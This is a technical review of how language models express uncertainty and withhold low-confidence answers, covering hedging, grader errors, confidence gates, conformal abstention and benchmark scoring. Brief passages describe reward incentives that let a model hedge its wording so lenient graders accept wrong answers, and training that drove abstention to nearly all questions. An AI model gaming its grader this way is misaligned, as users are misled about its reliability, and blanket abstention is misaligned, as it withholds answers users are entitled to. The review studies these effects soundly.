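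A phrase may indicate a different level of confidence on one set of questions than on another. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) studied 13 models on 11 datasets. For each phrase, the study averaged how consistent a model's repeated answers were when it used that phrase, then used the average to predict consistency elsewhere. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. Different phrases also had similar averages. Most models appeared to rank the phrases in a stable order, but for several of them much of that stability came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. Because the study measured consistency and not accuracy, it shows only that the phrases lack a fixed meaning for the model, not how they relate to whether its answers are correct.

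Training could give hedges a fixed numerical meaning. Suppose a developer sets "possibly" at 40%, "probably" at 70% and "almost certainly" at 95%, and scores the model's choice of phrase as if it had reported the number. Under the Brier formula, the best phrase is the one whose number is closest to the true chance of being correct. If that chance is 60%, "probably" loses an average of 0.01 points compared with reporting 60%, and "possibly" loses 0.04. Tan and colleagues prove a similar result for other sound rewards, under which the best choice is always the nearest allowed value above or below the true chance.

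*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) estimates a model's confidence from how well its repeated answers agree, then selects a matching hedge using a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), fine-tuning on such hedges improves their calibration. But the hedges are still based on how consistent the model's answers are, not on whether they are correct. A developer could instead base the hedges on confidence estimates trained on graded answers.

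### How readers interpret hedges

Even a hedge that matches the model's accuracy can mislead, because people read the same words differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses the average of several readers' ratings as the correct interpretation of a hedge, but notes that individual readings vary substantially. A phrase calibrated for the average reader will therefore overstate the model's confidence to some people and understate it to others.

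How people interpret a hedge also depends on the subject. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. When events were equally common, people took the phrase to mean a higher probability for those with more severe consequences. "Possibly" may therefore suggest different probabilities in answers about a cold and a rare disease, even if the model is right equally often when it uses the word in each case.

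*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rank probability words much as people do but assign them higher probabilities. If a model chose its words this way, readers would infer a lower probability than the one the model had assigned. For a similar reason, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives language models human ratings as a guide when they score a list of hedges.

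*U-Lens* (2026) cites studies in which a model's verbal expressions of uncertainty changed how much people trusted it, relied on it and agreed with it, and how well they did their tasks.

### How graders handle hedged answers

The reward trains a model to report the chance that the grader will accept its answer, and hedged wording makes that chance differ from the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a language model acting as judge accepts a fifth of wrong answers because they are hedged. An answer with a 30% chance of being right then has a 44% chance of passing, so the model earns the most reward by reporting 44%. The correctness reward would also encourage hedged wording. Che and colleagues warn that a judge of this kind weakens the guarantee that models report their confidence accurately, and they limit their claims to grading by a program.

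Their own program made the opposite mistake, marking right answers wrong, often because the wording differed from the reference. When they checked its grades by hand, these cases made up between 5% and 13% of all answers to the hard questions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes both kinds of error in language-model judges. Judges without a reference answer tend to accept wrong answers, and those that rely only on references reject correct answers that the references omit. When grades contain these errors, even a proper scoring rule can favour the worse of two methods for calibrating confidence.

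Some graders, such as the AA-Omniscience grader, instead count certain hedged replies as abstentions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) calls the share of questions not attempted the "hedging rate" and notes that measuring accuracy only on attempted questions encourages hedging.

Human raters make these mistakes too. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two raters agreed on 92.5% of the correctness labels they both assigned. But both marked all 19 requests for clarification in their shared sample as wrong answers, which the rules counted as abstentions. A later check changed 247 labels across the whole study.

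## Withholding answers below a confidence threshold

Once every answer has a confidence score, a developer can use selective answering, in which the system withholds any answer whose score is below a threshold. The model doesn't have to be trained to abstain.

A developer can set the threshold at a chosen confidence, such as 85%, or at whatever score releases the desired share of answers. Releasing a desired share requires only that right answers mostly score higher than wrong ones. Using a chosen confidence also requires calibrated scores. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested raw and calibrated scores from Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, at thresholds of 65% and 85%. With raw scores, the thresholds released 71% of the answers on average, and 36% of those were wrong. After the researchers recalibrated the scores on 500 graded questions,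 the thresholds released 20%, and 23% of those were wrong.

### Four ways to score an answer

The simplest estimator is the answer's average log-probability. A model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and gives each a probability. If the two tokens of "15 June" have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the score is the average of ln 0.5 and ln 0.8, or −0.46. The score takes almost no extra computation, but doubt about wording lowers it just as doubt about facts does, since a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". The score can also be too high when the doubt arose earlier in the response. For example, a model may guess a date in its written reasoning and then copy it into the answer with near certainty.

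P(True) uses a second prompt to ask the model whether its proposed answer is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True" relative to "False".

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. It groups two answers together if each implies the other, then applies the same entropy formula as R-Tuning-U to the groups. If seven of ten samples give 3 July and three give 15 June, the entropy is 0.61, while ten different dates give 2.30. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found an average AUROC across 30 combinations of models and tasks of 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a correctness probe. But the grouping can go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital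 service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others, the method treated these as different answers and flagged a correct reply.

These three estimators compute their scores from the model alone, without reference answers. The correctness probe does too, but training it requires graded answers. With any of the four, a developer needs graded answers to measure how many of the released answers are wrong.

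### The risk-coverage curve

To compare gates, researchers rank the answers by score and calculate the risk as the gate releases more of them. Suppose five answers, from the highest score to the lowest, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Releasing one or two gives a risk of 0%, three gives 33%, four gives 25% and all five give 40%. Plotting these figures against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Their average, 20%, summarises the curve, and lower is better. If the third and fourth answers swapped places, the average would drop to 13%, although the answers would be the same.

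A model trained to abstain has only one coverage and one risk, so it appears as a single point on a plot of risk against coverage. To compare such a model with a gate, Zhang and colleagues adjust the gate's threshold until both answer the same share of questions.

### Better answers or better choices

At equal coverage, one system can have a lower risk than another because it produces fewer wrong answers or because it withholds more of them. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a gate withholds 40 answers, of which 30 were wrong. That leaves 10 errors in 60 answers, a risk of 17%. In this example, 75% of the withheld answers were wrong, a share that Zhang and colleagues call the system's distinguishing ability.

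Now suppose that training also corrects eight of the errors that the gate released but spoils two of the right answers. The net gain of six leaves 4 errors in 60 answers, a risk of 7%. Answering ability is this net gain divided by the number of answers given, here 10%. If r₀ is the original risk, c the coverage, A the answering ability and D the distinguishing ability, then

risk = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c.

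In the example, this is 0.667 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.067.

Zhang and colleagues used this formula to compare TruthRL with gates on the same three starting models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B), using three sets of factual questions and no retrieved documents. On average, 59% of the answers that log-probability withheld were wrong, compared with 75% for P(True) and 85% for semantic entropy. TruthRL scored 84%, so it was no better than semantic entropy at choosing when to abstain. It still had a lower risk, 27% against 31%, because its answers had improved. Its answering ability was 5%, compared with zero for a gate that leaves the answers unchanged.

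The arithmetic is exact, but the formula scores each abstention against the original model's answer. It therefore counts a sensible abstention as a mistake if TruthRL lost the correct answer during training, and an over-refusal as a success if TruthRL learned the correct answer during training. TruthRL's 84% may overstate or understate how well its abstentions match the questions it would now get wrong.

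### Training for accuracy first

If better answers explain TruthRL's advantage, a developer can train for accuracy alone, then add a filter that withholds low-confidence answers. Zhang and colleagues call this method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They train the model with a right-or-wrong reward and no option to abstain, then fit a confidence estimator to the trained model.

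The next table gives the average risk over the nine model-dataset combinations. Each row compares three systems at the same coverage, and both gates use a correctness probe. The average coverages are calculated from the published figures.

| Trained method | Coverage | Risk of trained method | Gate on original model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, +0.5 for abstaining | 55% | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
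| TruthRL, 0 for abstaining | 56% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, −0.5 for abstaining | 55% | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Training a model to abstain with R-Tuning or UCPO (described below) worked less well than putting a gate on the original model. TAPS had a lower risk than TruthRL, its only serious competitor, in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was lower by an average of 1.5 percentage points. All of that lead comes from Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three models built to reason before answering, where TAPS's risk was 5 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher. When TAPS used semantic entropy instead of the probe, its average lead over TruthRL fell to 0.2 points.

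Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting, but on Llama it often made the three estimators that need no labels worse at ranking answers. The probe's ranking suffered less, probably because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to the trained model's activations. The accuracy gains usually outweighed the poorer ranking, and training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons at equal coverage.

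A language model graded the answers. On a sample of 300, it disagreed with human graders 27 times, and in 25 of those cases it rejected a correct answer. The true risks are therefore probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

All three models had between 7 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and every question had a short factual answer. Zhang and colleagues also trained and tested on questions from the same dataset each time, so their results do not show how TAPS performs on questions from a different dataset.

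### Why changing TruthRL's reward hardly changed its coverage

To change TruthRL's coverage, a developer has to train another model with a different reward for abstaining, and even that had little effect in these experiments. The three rewards in the table should move the threshold from 75% to 25%, but average coverage stayed within half a point of 55.5%. In eight of the nine settings, coverage varied by less than five points. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage fell when it should have risen, from 46% with a reward of +0.5 for abstaining to 38% with a reward of −0.5.

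In a further test, Qwen2.5-7B answered almost every question when abstaining earned the same reward as an error (−1). When the reward for abstaining was raised to −0.9, the share of questions it answered dropped abruptly, although it should still have answered any question it was more than 5% likely to get right. Raising the reward further made little difference.

Zhang and colleagues point to the training dynamics that Che and colleagues described. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could produce this pattern, although neither team tested that. Suppose a group contains four errors, which earn −1 each, and one abstention, which earns *a*. The abstention's reward is 4(*a* + 1)/5 above the group's average, and the standard deviation is 2(*a* + 1)/5. Its advantage is therefore 2, whether *a* is −0.9 or +0.5. If *a* is exactly −1, all five rewards are equal and the advantage is zero. One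 abstention among four right answers always has an advantage of −2. The size of the abstention reward matters only in groups that mix right answers, errors and abstentions.

The same three rewards made much more difference in Wei and colleagues' own runs, which gave the model retrieved documents.

A developer could apply a confidence threshold to the answers of a model trained with TruthRL, but this could only lower coverage, because the model produces no answer to the questions where it abstains. On Qwen3-8B, this combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage but did worse near the coverage TruthRL has without the threshold.

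### UCPO's changing reward

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, blame the fixed reward. It discourages abstention whenever most answers in a group are right, even if the rest are wrong, and on hard questions it can teach the model to abstain on everything. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and rewarded abstention at least half as much as a right answer, the model's abstention rate rose to nearly 100%.

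UCPO compares answers only with other answers. It then sets the advantage of an abstention to a multiple γ of the advantage of a right answer:

γ = (1 − u) × w/(u + w) − u × r/(r + w),

where r, w and u are the shares of right, wrong and uncertain responses in the group. With two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, γ is 0.42, so training encourages abstention. With four right, one wrong and three abstentions, γ is −0.14.

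In the UCPO paper's own tests, the method raised the share of Llama's mathematics answers that were correct from 19% to 28%. On general multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B reached 80% with UCPO, compared with 73% after ordinary training, but its combined score for accuracy and willingness to answer fell from 73.0 to 70.8. Neither comparison held the share of questions answered constant, so the improvements may come partly from answering fewer questions.

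Zhang and colleagues found that, after UCPO training, Qwen3-8B answered 41% of the questions on PopQA and got 72% of those wrong. At the same coverage, a gate on the original model would have got 52% wrong. One possible reason is that UCPO ignores any group that doesn't contain both a right and a wrong answer. Training on a question that the model always gets wrong, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday, would then never teach it to abstain.

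### Gates on unfamiliar questions

Terven and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-14B on 8,000 graded answers to TriviaQA questions, training it to read a question and an answer and predict whether the answer is right. Compared with a gate on calibrated P(True), this selector raised average coverage on new TriviaQA questions from 20% to 31% and cut risk from 23% to 15%. Most of the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the P(True) gate released only two of 2,000 answers. Recalibrating P(True) on the same 8,000 grades brought no improvement, so the selector must have learned to rank answers better.

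They also tried four kinds of reinforcement learning, with inconclusive results. Those runs used only 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector, so they are weak evidence about which approach is better in general.

On another dataset, NQ-Open, the selector's confidence was far too high. At the 65% threshold, at most 35% of the released answers should have been wrong, but 46% were. The researchers' scoring penalises errors more at higher thresholds and gives zero for abstaining on every question. The selector scored below zero, so always abstaining would have been better. The grader had marked some right answers as wrong, and correcting the mistakes the researchers found raised the selector's score close to zero, but not above it.

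Correctness probes have the same weakness. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes and scored them on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, their best simple probe scored 0.63 when trained and tested on the same dataset, 0.46 when trained on a range of other datasets, and 0.32 when trained on a single dataset for a different task. The probability of the whole answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 in all three cases. On long answers, the probe's score dropped from 0.32 to 0.12 or less, and answer probability was no better than chance.

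Stacey and colleagues note that *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) also found that probes rarely beat untrained estimators on unfamiliar data. Zhang and colleagues took their probe from that paper. The good results for answer probability seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' comparison, where it came last. Zhang and colleagues' models reasoned in writing before answering, so their answer probabilities may not have reflected their uncertainty.

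### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy can catch a model that correctly gives the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C on one attempt but gives KRAS G12D on the next. It misses errors that a model repeats every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that Qwen3-4B often gave the same answer in every sample, so many of its answers, right and wrong, had an entropy of zero. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have zero entropy and 12 of those are wrong. An entropy threshold cannot separate the 12 from the other 48, so even the strictest one leaves an error rate of 20% among the answers given. A developer who needed 5% could reach it only by withholding every answer or by luck in choosing which of the 60 to give.

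They found a floor of this kind with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. Gates based on entropy or answer probability could not get risk below 15% unless they released hardly any answers. When the researchers chose thresholds to meet stricter targets, actual error rates stayed well above those targets. Combining the entropy score with a correctness probe lowered the floor and brought error rates closer to the targets. On the hardest medical questions, though, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the gate meet its targets.

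Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the problem directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 extra samples for each wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if all 15 agreed with it. They then tested how well each estimator separated right answers from each kind of error. The table shows their AUROC figures, averaged over four models and two datasets.

| Estimator | Learns from reference answers | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
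|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | no | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | no | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Correctness probe | yes | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, plus one on a second model | yes | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy is the best of the label-free estimators on errors that vary and the worst on errors that repeat. It does slightly worse than chance on repeated errors because they hardly vary, by definition, while right answers sometimes do. The probe does much better on them, but this doesn't mean the model detects its own mistakes, since a probe can also learn which kinds of question tend to mislead the model. The second model helps because, like the shared correctness predictors described earlier, it can draw on information that the first lacks. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 10% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

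Larger models may not solve the problem. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that vary became much rarer with size, but errors that repeat did not. *HACK* (2025) studied wrong answers to questions that a model could answer correctly under other conditions. Between 9% and 43% of these wrong answers came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that the same confident errors recur across different settings, so they are not just noise.

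### Stopping a chain of reasoning midway

A model that reasons in writing may produce thousands of tokens for an answer that the gate then withholds. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) apply the gate during the reasoning instead. They let a model finish many solutions to mathematics problems, grade the final answers, and label every point in a solution with the grade its answer received. A probe learns from these labels to estimate the chance that the final answer will be right, given what the model has written so far. The system checks this estimate at every token and abstains as soon as the estimate falls below a threshold.

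The threshold is the value of an abstention relative to a right answer. If passing a problem to a human expert is worth 30% as much as a right answer, the system stops once its chance of success drops below 30%.

The method helped most on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Phi-3-mini solved 16% of them without abstaining. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best gate that decided before the reasoning began. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 43% without abstaining, the figures were 91% and 69%. Deciding before the reasoning saves the most computation, but the method achieved 92% to 95% of that saving at 90% abstention and 63% to 86% at 10% abstention.

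Davidov and colleagues compared their method only with gates that decide at the start or at a fixed early point, so their results don't show that stopping early selects answers as well as reading the finished solution. Stopping early can also lose correct answers, because a model may notice and fix a mistake later in its solution. Davidov and colleagues prove that, with exact estimates of the chance of success, their rule's average reward is at least as high as that of answering everything or deciding from the question alone. A check at a later fixed point can still do better if enough solutions recover before that point.

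Their probe also transferred well between datasets, unlike the probes for factual questions. After training on GSM8K's school-level problems, it did almost as well on OlympiadBench as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. This fits the earlier explanation that the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure.

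## What held-out tests can certify

A confidence threshold may not match the share of released answers that are correct. When Terven and colleagues applied their selector to a new dataset with a 65% threshold, 46% of the answers it released were wrong. To learn how often released answers are wrong, a developer needs a held-out set, meaning labelled questions not used to train the model or its confidence estimator.

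### A plain audit

Suppose a developer freezes a gate, runs it on held-out questions, grades 300 of the answers it releases and finds that all are right. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below about 1%.

The 95% means that if a gate's true rate is 1% or more, an audit of this kind will wrongly clear it less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular gate has a 95% probability of being below 1%, because that probability also depends on how good the gate was likely to be before the test.

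If some answers are wrong, the developer can use an exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 to find the highest error rate at which a result this good would still occur 5% of the time. The third column of the table gives that limit for a single gate.

| Errors in 300 released answers | Observed rate | Upper limit, one gate fixed in advance | Upper limit, best of 20 gates |
|---|---|---|---|
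| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 2.7% | 4.8% | 6.4% |

Stricter error limits require larger audits. A developer needs at least 59 released answers without an error to claim an error rate below 5%, and about 3,000 to claim a rate below 0.1%.

### Choosing the threshold on the same questions

These figures assume that the developer chose the gate before looking at the audit. Suppose instead that the developer tries 20 gates, each with a true error rate of exactly 1%, and reports the one with the fewest errors. Each gate has a 4.9% chance of an audit with no errors. If the audits were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one had no errors, and the developer would then wrongly claim an error rate below 1%. The real chance is lower because thresholds applied to the same answers overlap heavily, but choosing a gate this way still favours those that did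 well in the audit by luck.

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of questions and audit it on another. A developer with too few labels for that can divide the 5% allowance by the number of gates, so each of the 20 must pass at 0.25%. As the last column of the table shows, a clean audit of 300 answers then supports a limit no lower than 2%, and a limit of 1% requires 597 clean answers.

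Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, measured how often a threshold chosen without a correction exceeds its error limit. They gave two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters conversational questions from CoQA and medical exam questions from MedMCQA, and aimed to keep errors to 15% of the answers given. In each of 100 random splits, they chose the threshold on one part of the data and tested it on the rest. When they chose the threshold that allowed the most answers while keeping the observed error rate within 15%, the test error rate exceeded the limit in 61% to 72% of splits. A threshold with a true error rate of exactly 15% would exceed the limit about half the time through luck in the test questions, so only the excess over 50% points to a badly chosen threshold.

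When the Clopper–Pearson limit replaced the observed rate, the error rate exceeded 15% in only 1–3% of splits, but coverage fell from 56–67% to 35–55%.

### Conformal abstention

One can choose and certify a threshold on the same questions without an extra penalty if the claim covers all questions, including those on which the system abstains. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method from conformal prediction, a family of techniques that turn any score, calibrated or not, into a statement about error.

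In the experiments, Gemini Pro answered each question once, then ten more times with more randomness. The confidence score was the model's estimate of how many of the extra answers agreed with the original. Like semantic entropy, this score measures consistency. The guarantee would hold for any score, but a useless one would make the system abstain far more often.

Each question has a loss of 1 if the system answers it wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. The developer takes a calibration set of n held-out questions with reference answers, works out the losses at every possible threshold, and picks the lowest threshold at which

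(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the chosen limit. With 199 questions and a limit of 5%, this allows nine wrong answers, because 10/200 is exactly 5%. A tenth would make it 11/200, or 5.5%.

The added 1 stands for the next user's question, which the rule counts as an error. This works if that question and the other 199 come from the same source, because each of the 200 is then equally likely to be the new one. If someone could grade all 200 and set the lowest threshold that leaves at most ten errors among them, the probability that the new question is one of those errors would be at most 10/200, or 5%.

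The developer can't grade the answer to the new question, so the rule allows only nine errors among the other 199. The resulting threshold is at least as strict as the imaginary one. A stricter threshold can turn a wrong answer into an abstention but can't create a wrong answer, so the probability of an error stays at or below 5%.

This 5% is an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so the true error rate with any one set may be higher or lower. If no two answers have the same score and the questions are independent, a threshold that just meets the rule with 199 questions has a 46% chance of a true error rate above 5%, and about a 10% chance of one above 7%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested stricter versions that hold with a chosen confidence for the calibration set actually used. With an exact binomial limit and 95% confidence, the developer could allow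 four errors in 199 questions instead of nine.

On Temporal Sequences, a set of questions about when a person could have been somewhere, the limit on wrong answers was 10%, and the gates were calibrated on up to 3,200 questions. With the largest calibration set, both gates stayed within the limit, but the one based on agreement abstained less often. It answered 8.2% of all test questions wrongly and abstained on 12%, while the gate based on log-probability answered 8.4% wrongly and abstained on 22%. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two gates did about equally well.

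Developers can also calibrate the removal of unsupported claims from a long answer in much the same way, instead of withholding all of it.

### Errors among all questions and errors among answers given

A limit on the share of all questions answered wrongly can still allow a high error rate among the answers given. Suppose a system answers 200 of 1,000 questions, and 50 of those answers are wrong. It meets a 5% limit, since 50 is 5% of all the questions, but a quarter of the answers users saw were wrong. A system could even meet the limit by withholding enough answers at random, which doesn't make the remaining answers more reliable.

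Someone who relies on the released answers needs a limit on the second number, the share of those answers that are wrong. The conformal proof doesn't supply one, because it applies only to quantities that never rise when the threshold gets stricter. This share can rise, because a stricter threshold may withhold a right answer, as the earlier example of five ranked answers showed.

Lin and Dong keep a running total, an idea they take from an earlier method called LEC. With an error limit of 15%, each wrong answer released adds 0.85 to the total, each right one subtracts 0.15, and abstentions leave it unchanged. The released answers are within the limit exactly when the total is zero or less, so it takes about six right answers to offset one error. Their rule goes down the ranking from the most confident answer and releases as many answers as it can while the total, divided by n, stays below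 zero by a margin of 0.85/(n + 1) at every step.

Lin and Dong report coverage of 43% to 62%, about 7 percentage points more than with Clopper–Pearson limits. They also report error rates above 15% in 7% to 14% of splits. They acknowledge that their proof holds only as the calibration set grows to infinity, so it guarantees nothing for a finite set.

The results are also open to doubt. A single right answer at the top of the ranking lowers the total by only 0.15, which is less than the margin. As written, the rule would therefore withhold every answer unless at least six tied for the highest score. The reported coverage must come from such ties or from a version of the rule that the paper does not describe. Also, with 1,500 calibration questions from CoQA, the average error rate was 14.5% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. That would normally put about a third of the splits above 15%,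 but the paper reports 12%. Clopper–Pearson limits, corrected for the number of thresholds, remain the safer choice for a developer who has to defend a stated error rate.

Calibration cannot fix a score that separates right answers from wrong ones badly. When Lin and Dong lowered the limit to 5%, their rule found no acceptable threshold in 16% of the splits on CoQA and 22% on MedMCQA. Under the rule, the model answered only about a tenth of the questions on average. One reason a strict limit can be unreachable is Phillips and colleagues' floor on risk, which came from errors that a model repeats every time.

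### What the guarantee assumes

A certified limit on the error rate applies to a whole stream of questions, so errors may be concentrated in one subject. Suppose a tenth of users' questions are about medicine, and the system answers half of those wrongly but makes no other errors. Its error rate over all questions is 5%, which meets a certified limit of 5%. To certify a limit for medicine alone, the developer needs enough labelled medical questions for a separate audit.

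Held-out tests also can't guarantee that any single answer is right. A system could meet a 5% error limit and still give the wrong date for Kalai's birthday every time someone asked. The statistics don't settle the philosophical question of whether a guarantee about a group of answers can make one of them count as known.

Future questions also have to resemble the calibration set. Conformal abstention requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. A change in the mix of questions can violate this requirement. Suppose a system answers 2% of easy questions and 17% of hard ones wrongly, and 80% of the calibration set is easy. Its overall error rate is then 5%. If users start to ask equal numbers of each, the rate rises to 9.5%, even though the model, the threshold and the answer to each question stay the same. Terven and colleagues'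 selector faced a bigger change, since the new dataset also altered how well its scores tracked correctness.

Once users' questions no longer resemble those from the old source, adding more questions from that source makes the estimate more precise only for the old population. The developer has to keep grading recent questions, but if each poor result leads to a new threshold, the developer is again choosing and auditing the threshold on the same data.

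The last assumption is that the grader is right. One Temporal Sequences question has the reference answer "1pm to 4pm". Gemini Pro gave those times, but in a long reply that also described where a woman had been all day. The word-overlap F1 score, a common automatic grader, marks a reply down for every word that is not in the reference. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 replies to such questions by hand and found that F1 had graded 45 of them wrongly. Recall, which measures only how much of the reference appears in the reply, had graded 13 wrongly. Neither made any mistakes on 100 TriviaQA questions.

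For Temporal Sequences they therefore had Gemini Pro itself rate how similar the reply and the reference were, and chose a cutoff that left four mistakes in the 100 hand-checked replies. They also worked out that the true number of errors is at most the number the grader counts plus the number of wrong answers it accepts. Applying the conformal rule to the hand-checked replies gives (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), so the true error rate could be up to about 5 percentage points above the measured one. A gate calibrated to a measured error rate of 5% therefore supports only the claim that the true rate is at most about 10%.

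A grader that rejects right answers does less harm than one that accepts wrong ones. It makes the gate stricter than necessary, which reduces coverage but leaves the claim true. Nearly all the mistakes Zhang and colleagues found in their language-model grader were rejections of right answers. Lin and Dong graded CoQA by F1 score with a cutoff of 0.5, so their 15% limit there is, strictly speaking, a limit on replies that share too few words with the reference answer.

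### Auditing models in public

Public benchmarks use held-out questions to compare models. In AA-Omniscience, the net score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

and partly correct answers and abstentions earn nothing. An error costs as much as a right answer earns, which sets the threshold for answering at 50%, as in TruthRL. The instructions to the model omit this threshold. They ask it to be clear when it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A model that answers at 30% confidence and one that waits for 90% could both claim to have followed them, whereas Kalai and colleagues would have the test state the threshold.

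Jackson and colleagues reported that only three of 36 models scored above zero when the test launched in November 2025. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the same version, according to Artificial Analysis, which runs the test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced that version with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. It dropped the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

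In the latest standings from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon leads version 1.1 with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Readers can use the published rates to work out roughly how two of these models reached their scores.

| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

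Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers than Carbon but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty to 0.5. The two models would then score about the same, with 56 for Carbon and 57 for Fable.

The company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, weights the same results differently. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate, as Jackson and colleagues define it, makes up another 5%. A model that abstained on everything would get the full 5%, a third of the 15% available for these results. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably abstained on nearly everything it didn't know, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original version, at 1%.

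Small differences in net score can come from luck in the choice of questions. With 3,000 questions and one attempt at each, Fable's score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, which is larger than the gap between Fable and Opus 5.5. Jackson and colleagues found that scores hardly changed when they repeated the test ten times, but they used the same questions each time, so the repeats measured only the randomness of the model's replies.

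Results by subject are even less reliable, though they may matter more to a user. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Jackson and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about single subjects from the 600 questions they made public. There are only about 14 questions for each of the 42 topics, and a model could answer all 14 correctly and still have a true error rate of 19%.

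Some of the grading rules are also debatable. If a model replies that it doesn't know who invented a famous thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the reply counts as not attempted, although Ginet is the reference answer. The instructions accept "100.2 million" where the reference is "100 million", but mark "28.1 million" as only partly correct where the reference is 28. A different grading model may grade such cases differently. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for some of its benchmarks in August, scores rose slightly although the models had not changed.

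These tests do not certify a product's error rate. AA-Omniscience uses questions chosen to be hard for the best models, so a model's error rate there may be far from its error rate on the questions people usually ask. An organisation that wants an error rate for its product has to audit the answers to its own questions.

### Measuring how well abstentions match errors

A model can raise its net score by learning more facts, by abstaining more often when errors outnumber right answers, or by choosing better which questions to abstain on. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, tried to measure only the last of these. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model abstains and the probability that its answer would be wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to abstain on the questions it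 is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its abstentions are unrelated to its errors.

The test takes two passes. The model may abstain in the first, and in the second it must answer the questions it skipped. Each question then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model abstained and whether its answer was wrong. The researchers assume that these outcomes depend on two hidden variables, the tendency to abstain and the tendency to err, which have a joint normal distribution. They find the correlation ρ between the two that best fits the four counts and convert it into a rank correlation, (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

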